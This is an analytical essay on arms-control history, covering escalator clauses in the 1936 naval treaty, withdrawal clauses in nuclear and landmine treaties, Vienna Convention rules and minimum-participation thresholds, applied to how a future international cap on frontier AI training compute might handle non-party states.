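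The parties now had to decide whether the trigger in Article 25 had occurred, and none of them could show that it had. A French diplomat, Cambon, said that his government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships, according to a telegram received on 1 March and kept in the U.S. State Department records. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, thought that the United States could not certify it either. He suggested using the weaker Article 26, according to a memorandum by Moffat, the department's head of European affairs, but that would have left the size limit in place.

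In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, a telegram of 8 March that President Roosevelt marked "OK", Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship. But he wrote that Japan's refusal to give information definitely affected American security. He also told London that the United States wanted no upper limit on the size or guns of its own battleships.

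Refusing to give information was not a trigger under Article 25, so American officials treated Japan's refusal as evidence. In their draft of the joint explanation, included in another telegram from the U.S. State Department, they argued that Japan's silence left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports they had received. The British government gave much the same reasoning in its note, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. By 1 April both governments had given notice under Article 25.

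This was a low standard of proof, but it gave the right answer, since Japanese shipbuilders had laid the keel of the battleship Yamato in November 1937. One argument for counting secrecy against a non-party is that it could otherwise block the clause by saying nothing. But states keep secrets for many reasons, and a party that already wanted to build could use the rule as a pretext.

France, the third party, had the same information about Japan as the others. But it announced that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE*. A 46,000-ton ship in the Pacific did not much alter France's position in the Mediterranean, whereas a general rise in battleship sizes might have forced it to build larger and more expensive ships.

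### A limit of 45,000 tons and a ship of 64,000

The United States began the three months of consultation asking for no ceiling. It agreed to one largely because of British arguments, but would not go below 45,000 tons. In May, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull instructed his ambassador to tell the British that they could accept 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns or recognise that no agreement on a limit was possible.

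The three parties signed a protocol setting the new limit on 30 June 1938, just under five months after they first questioned Tokyo. British ministers told Parliament that 45,000 tons was higher than they had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) also records that Britain did not intend for the present to build any ship over 40,000 tons, and hoped the other European naval powers would do the same.

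Britain had a particular reason to worry about Europe, because its separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union had to change when the main limit did. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day. A Japanese ship had thus raised the tonnage Germany was allowed, whereas in 1936 the increase had spread from Europe to the Pacific. The British figure of 40,000 tons and the French figure of 35,000 were attempts to stop this spread, but neither was binding. Germany's battleship Bismarck, begun in 1936, came to more than 41,000 tons while Germany was still promising Britain to stay within 35,000.

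The parties had also underestimated the Japanese ship. Yamato displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure, which excluded fuel, so their estimate of 46,000 tons was about 28 per cent too low. The ship carried nine 18.1-inch guns, which the Japanese navy officially described as 40-centimetre weapons, or just under 16 inches, to conceal their size. The parties were right that Japan had exceeded the limit but wrong about how far, and that error matters most for a limit meant to rise in proportion to an outsider's weapon. Parties to an AI agreement would also have to estimate both whether an outside system exceeded their limit and by how much.

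The error had little influence on the new limit, because the Americans had not derived their figure from Japan's ships. In his May telegram, Hull described 45,000 tons as the result of a careful study of American needs. The next American battleships also had to fit through the Panama Canal, according to the encyclopedia article *Second London Naval Treaty*. Article 25 allowed each party to depart from the treaty's limits as far as it considered necessary, so a party could respond to an outsider's ship with an increase based on its own plans. Displacement and gun calibre also proved poor guides to naval power in the coming war, in which American carrier aircraft sank both Yamato and its sister ship Musashi.

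### Who could use the higher limits

The 1930 treaty barred Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships before 1937. Britain laid down the first two of its King George V class on 1 January 1937, the first permitted day. The gun limit remained uncertain for another three months, but heavy guns and their turrets take so long to make that the Admiralty had to choose a calibre well before construction began. It chose 14 inches, the limit in the 1936 treaty.

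Switching to 16-inch guns after Japan's refusal would have meant redesigning the ships and waiting for new turrets. According to Military Wiki, Britain kept the smaller gun in all five ships of the class because it could not delay construction. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes a schedule approved in January 1936 that called for ten new battleships to be laid down by 1940–41. Germany and Italy were already building theirs.

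The United States had more time because it did not lay down its first new battleship, the North Carolina, until October 1937. Its designers had planned for four-gun 14-inch turrets that they could replace with three-gun 16-inch ones, and they made the change once Japan had declined. The change left the ship with armour that could not withstand shells from guns as powerful as its own, and the navy ordered no more ships of that design after the first two. The South Dakota class that followed had heavier protection on the same 35,000 tons, so its ships were short and cramped.

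The higher tonnage limit took even longer to result in a finished ship. American designers began work on the 45,000-ton Iowa class in 1938, and the first ship entered service in February 1943. Yamato had been in service since December 1941, and the treaty had been due to expire at the end of 1942. Britain planned 16-inch guns for the two battleships of its 1938 programme and laid them down in 1939, but it stopped work when war came and never finished either ship.

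Of the two states that invoked Article 25, the United States, with an ocean on either side, got larger ships several years later, while Britain, which was closer to danger, got nothing it could use. A higher limit mainly helps a party that has time, money and a design ready, so a party that expects the limit to rise has good reason to prepare. With battleships, that meant designing a turret ring that could take either size of gun. A state under a cap on training compute might assemble the chips and power for a run well above the cap, and the other parties could not easily tell this from preparation to cheat. If the agreement forbids such preparation, the right to exceed the original cap may come too late to matter, as the right to build larger ships did for Britain.

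### Whether the clause kept the treaty alive

On a sympathetic reading, these clauses let the parties adjust a treaty that would otherwise have collapsed. That was the hope in 1936. According to the statement to the Senate committee, available on ibiblio, rigidity had doomed the Washington treaty, and a more flexible one "may be more enduring". In June 1938 the parties still had a ceiling on battleships, which the Americans had not wanted at first, and they continued to exchange building plans and limit aircraft carriers and submarines. In a Michigan State University thesis, *UNITED STATES NAVAL POLICY IN THE DISARMAMENT ERA, 1921-1937*, Andrade judges that the naval treaties as a whole generally improved American security.

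On the other reading, the clauses only reflected a race that had already begun. Japan had started on its giant ships before anyone invoked Article 25, and no wording in a treaty it had rejected would have stopped it. The US Navy was discussing 16-inch guns in the summer of 1936, and the 1938 limit matched what the Americans already meant to build. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the period, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, which treats the final treaty as hardly a limit. War began in Europe fourteen months after the protocol, and a separate article then allowed Britain and France to suspend whatever limits remained.

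The second reading fits the battleships better. It is hard to find one that the parties would have built larger or sooner without Article 25, except perhaps an American ship of over 45,000 tons, and the Panama Canal was an obstacle to that anyway. The treaty survived after June 1938, but this does not prove much, because Britain, France and the United States were not arming against one another and had little reason to abandon the treaty once it allowed what each of them wanted.

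In 1936 the parties were rivals, since Japan was still bound by Part III. The clause there kept the treaty formally in force until it expired, but only by letting each party decide for itself what its security required. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would also have rivals inside it. Its drafters could copy Article 25's delay and its duty to report, but they should not expect a response as calm as the one in 1938 when one party claims that an outsider has forced it to exceed the limits.

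## Leaving a treaty because of what an outside state does

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a nuclear test ban that a party could leave if an outside state set off a nuclear explosion that might endanger the party's security. The naval treaty of 1936 had also specified which actions by non-parties would release its parties. Within a year the negotiators had replaced the proposed condition with a general right to leave after "extraordinary events". According to Shaker (2016), later arms control treaties have largely copied the general version.

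### How a nuclear test became an "extraordinary event"

The Anglo-American text of 27 August, the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962), would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The next day the American delegate, Arthur Dean, told the disarmament conference that his government would sign either this draft or a companion draft banning tests everywhere, according to the United Nations record. As Shaker summarises it, a party could withdraw in any of these cases:

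- Another party had not fulfilled its obligations.
- A non-party had conducted nuclear explosions in circumstances that might jeopardise the withdrawing party's national security.
- Nobody could identify the state behind an explosion, and it would have been either a violation, if a party was responsible, or a possible danger to the withdrawing party's security, if a non-party was.

The last of these meant a party could leave without proving who was responsible. A similar problem could arise with AI if a powerful model appeared online and nobody could establish which country's developers had trained it.

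France, which already had nuclear weapons, and China, which was developing them, were the important non-parties. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators in March 1963 that one nuclear power and one aspiring nuclear power might not join a test ban at the outset (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963).

The final talks began in Moscow that July. Averell Harriman led the American delegation, Lord Hailsham led the British, and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko led his country's. Hailsham had raised questions about the 1962 draft, but Harriman insisted on presenting it to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*.

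Gromyko did not want a withdrawal clause because he thought it would make the treaty look weak, but he also said that his government would have to re-examine the situation if France kept testing. Harriman, in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, recorded Hailsham's answer that governments with such circumstances already in mind should write them down. Hailsham added that a clause would provide for notice and so prevent a sudden exit. Harriman said that Washington would feel differently about the clause if the Soviets could promise that China would join within a reasonable time. Gromyko could not promise that, and Harriman then asked for wording broad enough to cover Chinese testing without naming any country.

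The delegates also considered dropping the clause and letting each government state its reservations separately. Harriman resisted, because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and he expected senators to add reservations of their own. After the next day's session, Harriman wrote in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he thought Gromyko would accept a withdrawal clause if the Americans gave up an article allowing nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

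Gromyko produced a Soviet text the following day. He praised it for not mentioning "violators", according to the US State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. But it allowed a party to leave over "extraordinary circumstances", which Harriman complained could mean almost anything. On Washington's instructions, Harriman proposed replacing the phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, and adding a time limit so that no party could use an old test as an excuse to leave.

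Gromyko objected that mentioning a nuclear explosion pointed a finger at somebody. Harriman replied that the explosion could be the work of "anyone outside the three", and that he did not expect the three negotiating governments to cheat. The US State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, reports that Hailsham then asked whether any reference to a nuclear event would be objectionable, even one that implied no violation. Gromyko answered, "Yes, indeed!" He preferred broader language that would cover explosions, and said everyone would understand what it referred to.

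On 20 July Gromyko offered to tie the circumstances to "the contents of the treaty", according to the US State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. According to the department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), an official at a meeting in Washington the next day found this acceptable. The final text has "subject matter" instead of "contents". Shaker credits the Americans with the compromise, but the telegram shows that Gromyko had already offered something very close to it.

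The Soviets apparently did not object to the grounds for withdrawal but wanted to avoid pointing too directly at China, a fellow communist state with which they were already quarrelling. On 23 July, Washington told Harriman to warn the Soviets that if they made a statement about France, the United States would make one about China, according to a note to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*.

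Rusk later told the Senate that both sides had wanted the general wording for its flexibility. But according to the telegrams, Harriman had hinted on 19 July that the talks might break down over his narrower version.

The event that the Americans had in mind came in October 1964, when China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere. China continued testing there until 1980 and France until 1974, but no party left the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of both countries and could keep developing weapons through underground tests, which the treaty allowed. Rusk had also told the senators in March that the United States would stay ready to resume testing, which made waiting less risky.

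An AI agreement might likewise leave its parties some room to improve their systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a cap on training compute because developers would find better data and algorithms. But C could use those improvements without a cap, so they would not protect A and B the way underground testing protected the nuclear powers.

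### The parts of the clause

Under the treaty's final article, a party may leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, and it must give the other parties three months' notice (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

Shaker concludes that the words "if it decides" leave it entirely to that party to judge whether such events have occurred. Even a breach by another party can count as such an event. The State Department's legal adviser told the Senate that the United States could treat a violation this way, although general treaty law would also give it a remedy.

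The article also says that a party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty", a phrase that settled an argument about legal theory. Adrian Fisher, an American negotiator, later explained that the Soviets believed any state could disregard a treaty that went against its supreme interests, and worried that a clause granting this right would suggest that it did not otherwise exist. The Americans wanted the right in the text for the Senate's sake. The reference to sovereignty let each side claim that the article matched its own theory.

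The main restriction is that the reason for leaving must relate to the treaty's subject matter, but this is a loose requirement. When Rusk discussed the same words in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), he gave the break-up of NATO as a possible ground for leaving. "Supreme interests" sounds more demanding than the 1962 draft's "national security", which it replaced, but only the withdrawing party decides whether its supreme interests are threatened.

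The clause's tense also imposes a small restriction, because the events must already "have jeopardized" the party's interests. In 1967 Brazil proposed changing the NPT to include circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" those interests, but the proposal attracted little attention. Read strictly, the clause would let A leave an AI agreement because of what C has done, but not because of a forecast of what C might do. In practice, however, A could describe C's half-built data centre as a danger that already exists.

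The NPT added in 1968 that a withdrawing party must notify the UN Security Council and state the events that it believes have jeopardised its interests. Other governments can dispute the statement, but they have no power to reject it.

Some governments wanted firmer limits on withdrawal. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) proposed that a party be allowed to leave the NPT only if another party failed to observe it or a third state was supplying nuclear weapons. This would have brought back the specific triggers of 1962, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the treaty, did not adopt it.

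A state that uses the clause may also find that others do not accept its departure. North Korea announced in 2003 that it had left the NPT, but Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal.

### North Korea, Iran and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. Neither was allowed to defend its whole territory, and from 1974 each could have only one site, with no more than 100 interceptors. The idea was that neither side would need to keep adding missiles if the other could not shoot them down. The treaty's supreme-interests clause let either side withdraw with six months' notice and a statement of reasons.

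President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The notice said that since 1972 "a number of state and non-state entities" had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that some were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It did not accuse Russia of a breach. It also did not name the countries it was referring to, but American officials had been talking about North Korea, Iran and Iraq for years.

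The threat was partly a forecast. A commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld had concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could threaten American territory within about five years of deciding to do so. The following month North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, though the last stage failed. In a public statement separate from the notice, which Finke quotes, Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The word "future" fits poorly with a clause about events that have already caused harm. North Korea did not flight-test a missile of intercontinental range until July 2017, fifteen years after the treaty ended.

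Bush's best argument for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was that a defence takes a long time to build. The first interceptors went into their silos in Alaska in 2004, and the system performed unevenly in tests for years afterwards. A government that waited for a North Korean test before leaving would have had nothing ready. But Bush had campaigned for missile defence in 2000, and his party had wanted it for much longer. The outside threat gave him a respectable reason for a policy he already favoured, and the withdrawal clause did not require anyone to establish whether he was leaving because of the threat or because he already wanted to.

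In 1999 and 2000 the Clinton administration had asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a national defence against a few missiles, and Russia refused. Without Russian consent, the United States could lawfully only keep all the limits or leave the treaty. A term like the escalator clause in the naval treaties could have let it add a fixed number of interceptors while other limits remained.

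The American withdrawal affected Russia even though Russia had not caused it, because an interceptor that can hit a North Korean missile might also hit a Russian one. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement on multiple-warhead missiles that had never taken effect. When Putin unveiled several new nuclear delivery systems in 2018, he presented them as a response to the withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, but concern about two weaker states' missiles had still led the United States to end a limit on the two largest nuclear powers.

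### China and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party, and over the next thirty years it built a large force of such missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had joined.

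Putin had already objected in 2007 that other countries, several of them near Russia, were acquiring missiles that only Russia and the United States had given up. Russian officials had also raised the idea of the two countries leaving the treaty together, but the Americans declined. In October 2007 the two governments called at the United Nations for other countries to accept the same ban, without success.

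American intelligence estimated that Russia began work on a new cruise missile, the 9M729, at about the same time. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a missile it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the violation. Russia could have responded to its armed neighbours by leaving the treaty openly, persuading other states to join, or cheating. It tried persuasion and, if the American account is right, also cheated. The supreme-interests clause would have allowed Russia to leave, but Russia would have been blamed for ending the treaty, and the United States would have been free to build missiles too.

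When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, he complained about both Russia and China, but the formal case was only about Russia. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations because of Russia's breach. It also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause, citing the same breach as the extraordinary event. The treaty ended on 2 August.

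Washington could probably have cited China's missiles too, because they were of the type the treaty covered and the clause left the judgement to the United States. But NATO's members had already agreed that Russia was in breach. Relying on that breach made it easier to blame Russia for the treaty's end, whereas citing China would have made the decision look more like an American choice.

It is hard to tell from the official reasons alone how much China mattered. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new intermediate-range missiles in Asia, preferably within months. In April 2024 the US Army sent a launcher that the treaty would have banned to the northern Philippines. These decisions suggest that China was a real consideration. But the Obama and Trump administrations had spent years pressing Russia to return to compliance, which would have been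 odd if they only wanted a pretext for leaving. Withdrawal gave the United States new options but put no limits on China, which refused to join a wider treaty and kept building missiles.

### Landmines on Russia's border

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, lets a party leave on six months' notice without citing extraordinary events if it explains its reasons in full. However, if the party is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

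Russia never joined the convention and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it. They said that security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated since their countries ratified the convention, and that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave.

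| State | Joined | Parliament approved exit | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

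Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the non-party argument most plainly. He said his country had an aggressive neighbour that was outside the convention and used mines ruthlessly. By early December 2026, all five states had been outside the convention for at least nine months.

But Russia was already outside the convention, with an enormous stockpile of mines, when each of the five joined. By the time they left, they thought Russia was more likely to attack them. A trigger based only on what weapons a non-party possessed would have been met on the first day, so it could not have distinguished 2012 from 2025. With AI, A and B might similarly tolerate a strong model in C for years, then decide they no longer could because C had started to threaten them.

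The choice also depended on each government's judgement. Norway borders Russia too and had the same information as its allies, but it stayed in the convention and publicly regretted Finland's decision.

Ukraine, which ratified the convention in 2005, had a much more urgent reason to leave. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but under the rule on armed conflict, withdrawal could not take effect while the fighting continued. In July the government therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation, arguing that its circumstances had changed fundamentally since ratification.

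Several other parties objected, and the legal case against suspension is strong. The convention does not provide for suspension, prohibits the use of mines "under any circumstances", and has an express rule for parties that want to withdraw during a war. If a party could suspend the convention whenever it could not withdraw, that rule would have no effect. Still, Ukraine was fighting an invader that had no duty to give up mines, and the objecting governments could not make Ukraine comply.

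The drafters meant the rule to keep parties bound when they would be most tempted to use mines. But it gave the five states in the table a reason to withdraw before any war, because they might be unable to leave if Russia attacked first. An AI agreement that prohibited withdrawal during a crisis could likewise cause nervous parties to leave before one began.

### When the treaty says nothing about leaving

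If A and B's AI agreement had no exit clause, they would have to rely on the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China and Russia are parties to the convention. The United States is not, but American officials accept many of its rules as customary law. Those rules give a party little basis for leaving a treaty because of what an outside state does.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. C therefore has no obligations under A and B's cap and cannot breach it. A and B cannot invoke Article 60 in response to C's conduct, because that article covers only a material breach "by one of the parties". If a party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it might in a disarmament treaty, Article 60 allows each of them to suspend its own duties.

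The drafters could address part of C's conduct by prohibiting parties from helping outsiders. The 1963 treaty did this for nuclear tests, and Gromyko readily accepted that provision at the first session on the drafts. If an AI agreement banned exports of advanced chips to non-parties, and B secretly supplied the chips for C's training run, B would be in breach and A could invoke Article 60 against B. The export ban wouldn't help A if C made its own chips or bought them from another non-party.

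A and B could also agree to end or relax the cap. Article 54 allows termination or withdrawal at any time with the consent of all the parties, and Article 57 sets the same rule for suspension. Two parties that both fear C might agree quickly. In a treaty with thirty parties, several might not fear C or might be selling to it, and one refusal could block the release of all the others.

Without consent, A might argue that the treaty contained an unwritten right to leave. Article 56 presumes that there is no such right unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state using the right must give twelve months' notice. Alliances are the usual example of treaties whose nature implies the right, but it is doubtful that a treaty limiting AI would qualify. Most arms control treaties since 1963 have included an express withdrawal clause, so B could argue that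 the parties left it out deliberately. A could reply with the Soviet theory that every state keeps the right to withdraw as part of its sovereignty, but that theory would make Article 56 nearly pointless.

### Whether C's progress would count as a fundamental change

The remaining possibility is Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A party can rely on such a change only if the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and its effect is "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". Finke suggests a likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories.

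The leading decision on Article 62, which concerned the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros project, makes this hard to accept. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build the project, a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. It argued, among other things, that communist rule had ended, the project had lost much of its economic value, and scientists now knew more about the environmental damage it would cause.

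The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's arguments in September 1997. It found that the old political system was not tied closely enough to the purpose of the dams, and that any fall in the project's profitability had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations. The judges did not regard the new environmental knowledge as "completely unforeseen", and they noted that the treaty had articles through which the parties could take it into account. They said that an argument from changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases, because treaties need to be stable. They held that the treaty was still in force even though both sides had violated it.

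The argument sometimes succeeds. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's decision to suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there. But the judges asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error in applying the rule, and the change in circumstances was the other party's own break-up in a war.

The first problem with Finke's case is foreseeability. Finke himself assumes that states with a smaller but real capability to develop frontier AI will remain outside the agreement, and he includes a withdrawal clause largely because one of them might catch up. Diplomats negotiating an actual cap would discuss the same possibility, probably at length, so A could hardly call C's progress unforeseen. A could argue that everyone had expected C to need ten years, but that it needed only one because of a new training method that used very few chips.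 This is a better argument, but the 1997 judgment suggests that a court would ask whether this kind of development was unforeseen, and the parties would have foreseen that a rival could catch up.

The parties could state in the preamble that they accepted the cap on the assumption that no outside state had a comparable system. This would make it easier to prove that C's weakness was an essential basis of their consent, but it would also be strong evidence that they had foreseen the assumption might fail.

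A would then have to show that its obligations had been transformed. The International Court said in a 1973 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland that the change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". A has to refrain from training models above 10²⁵ FLOP both before and after C's advance. The advance makes the consequences of keeping that promise much worse for A, as the dams' loss of value did for Hungary. This comparison puts A at a disadvantage, but it does not settle the matter, because a court might well take a threat to national survival more seriously than a bad investment.

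A court might never hear the dispute. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so each would probably announce its own reading of Article 62. A would claim to be free, B would accuse A of a breach, and B might then suspend its own duties under Article 60. The cap would then end without the notice or consultation that a clause in the treaty could have required.

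This is a good reason for A and B to specify what happens if C catches up. With a trigger like the one in the 1962 draft, each would know which events the other feared and would find it harder to leave on an unrelated pretext. But the trigger might miss the event that matters, such as an open-weights release that gives C a comparable system. The supreme-interests clause would cover that case and almost any other. Finke recommends this general clause, though he would leave out any right of withdrawal if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

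Parties who want the cap to hold whatever C does can state in the treaty that they expect outside states to advance and accept the cap anyway. A party that later wanted to leave could not then plausibly claim under Article 62 that C's progress had been unforeseen.

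## How conditions on participation change who joins

A rule about when a treaty's duties start or end also affects which states join. If states A and B will keep to their cap whatever state C does, C can benefit from their restraint without giving anything up. C may lose that benefit by staying outside if their restraint depends on its conduct. Governments have used this effect mostly when a treaty starts, through minimum participation thresholds. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), and economists who study those treaties have worked out in some detail which states join when there is a threshold.

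### Ten states that could each hold back

No third party can enforce a treaty between states, so each member needs its own reason to stay. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from this point, and his *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives a version of the analysis that needs little more than arithmetic.

Suppose that there are ten identical states, and that a state loses 3.5 by restraining itself but gives each of the ten a benefit of 1, whether or not they restrain themselves. When z states restrain themselves, each of them gets z − 3.5 and each of the others gets z.

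| States holding back | Each of them gets | Each other state gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

A state that holds back alone gives up 3.5 and gains 1, a net loss of 2.5, so no state does it. If three states hold back together, each still loses 0.5, but if four do, each gains 0.5. A treaty therefore needs at least four members to leave them better off.

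If four states sign a treaty with a threshold of four, none of them wants to leave. After one exit, the remaining three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. The six outsiders have no reason to join, because each already gets 4 from the members' restraint and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member.

Every state would therefore rather be one of the six that stay out. Barrett notes that if the states decide one after another, the first six refuse and the last four join. A government in this position gains by announcing early that it will never sign.

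A threshold of ten gets all ten states to join only if they would let the treaty lapse when one is missing. In that case each state chooses between 6.5 and nothing, so all of them should join. But if one refuses, or joins and later leaves, the other nine can get 5.5 each by carrying on, against 0 if they let the treaty lapse. They can soon rewrite the threshold or sign a new treaty. The tenth state expects this, so it stays out and collects 9.

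Governments can always renegotiate, so even if the treaty contains a threat that would lower each of the nine states' payoffs by 5.5, it is hard to believe they would carry it out. Barrett finds the same limit when the game repeats indefinitely. A state that cheated could make amends by holding back for one round while the other nine did not. Each of the nine would get 1 in that round but could get 6.5 by forgiving the cheat at once, so they would forgive it. With these numbers, full cooperation cannot last among more than four states.

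The theory also implies that large treaties hold together best when there is least to gain. If restraint cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would join, because if one left, the other nine would each lose 0.5 by continuing and would stop. But the ten states would gain only 5 in total. At a cost of 3.5, they would gain 65 in total if all ten joined, but only four join, and the total gain is 26.

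In laboratory versions of such games, groups have provided more of the shared benefit when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. This mildly supports demanding thresholds, but the experimenter enforces the threshold in these games, and states have no equivalent enforcer.

Full membership does not prove that a treaty has solved the problem. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that states can get everyone to sign by asking too little of each. A cap on training compute set far above what any developer planned to use might attract nearly every government without restraining any of them.

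### When one outsider can undo the benefit

In this example, an outsider only withholds its own contribution. If one of the ten states refuses, each of the others loses 1 and keeps the rest. An outsider that builds frontier AI might do much more damage.

The result changes if the benefit of 10 arrives only when all ten states hold back, perhaps because a single uncontrolled system anywhere would harm everyone. Ten states together still gain 6.5 each, but nine would get nothing for their restraint and lose 3.5 each, so they really would stop after one exit. This makes the threshold of ten believable, and any state that wants the 6.5 has good reason to join if it expects the others to do the same. The arrangement is still vulnerable to a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government can end it for the other nine by doing what it would have done anyway.

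A threat to let duties lapse therefore deters an outsider only if the parties would be better off carrying it out than continuing without the outsider. In the original example, six outsiders are always building, and a clause that ended the treaty for that reason would leave each of the four members 0.5 worse off, so they would have good reason to amend it.

Parties can also reduce their restraint by degrees. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes environmental coalitions that do more when a state joins and less when one leaves, which punishes both the state that leaves and the members that remain. The naval escalator clauses had a similar effect. A partial threat is easier to believe because carrying it out does less harm to the parties making it, but it also deters less.

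Which example fits AI better depends on what the cap is for. If every additional frontier developer adds some risk of an accident, each state's restraint helps a little, as in the first example. If one uncontrolled system would be fatal, the second fits better. If the parties mainly fear losing their lead, which states stay outside matters more than how many do, and neither example fits because both treat all ten states as equals.

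### A list of 44 states and a right to waive the conditions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the listed states are those that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

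The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) has never come into force. A declaration by its supporters, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, lists 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, including 35 of the 44 required, leaving nine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, last updated in April 2026, also lists 178 ratifications but says eight required states have yet to ratify, probably because the two sources count Russia differently.

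Of the eight that have never ratified, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia cited the American failure to ratify. The US Senate had voted 51–48 against ratification in 1999. Other holdouts have also tied their decision to the American one, so several governments can each blame another for the delay.

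The threshold puts little pressure on these states, because most of the restraint exists without the treaty. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017, but the older nuclear powers declared their own moratoriums. The treaty's organisation has also built a worldwide network of sensors, although the treaty is not in force. A state on the list therefore gets much of what the treaty offers without the binding duty or the on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Its position is roughly that of the tenth state in the worked example.

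The states that have ratified cannot easily get around the list. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that if the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of them could ask for a conference on how far states had met the requirements. They have held these conferences regularly, but cannot simply use one to strike a state from the list. The treaty's organisation still called entry into force a central priority in its report on 2025 (CTBTO, 2026).

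The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967 to ban nuclear weapons from their region, began with equally demanding conditions for entry into force (Article 29 in NTI's consolidated text, *Treaty of Tlatelolco*). Every state in the region had to ratify. Outside powers with territories there and all states with nuclear weapons had to accept protocols addressed to them, and the members had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

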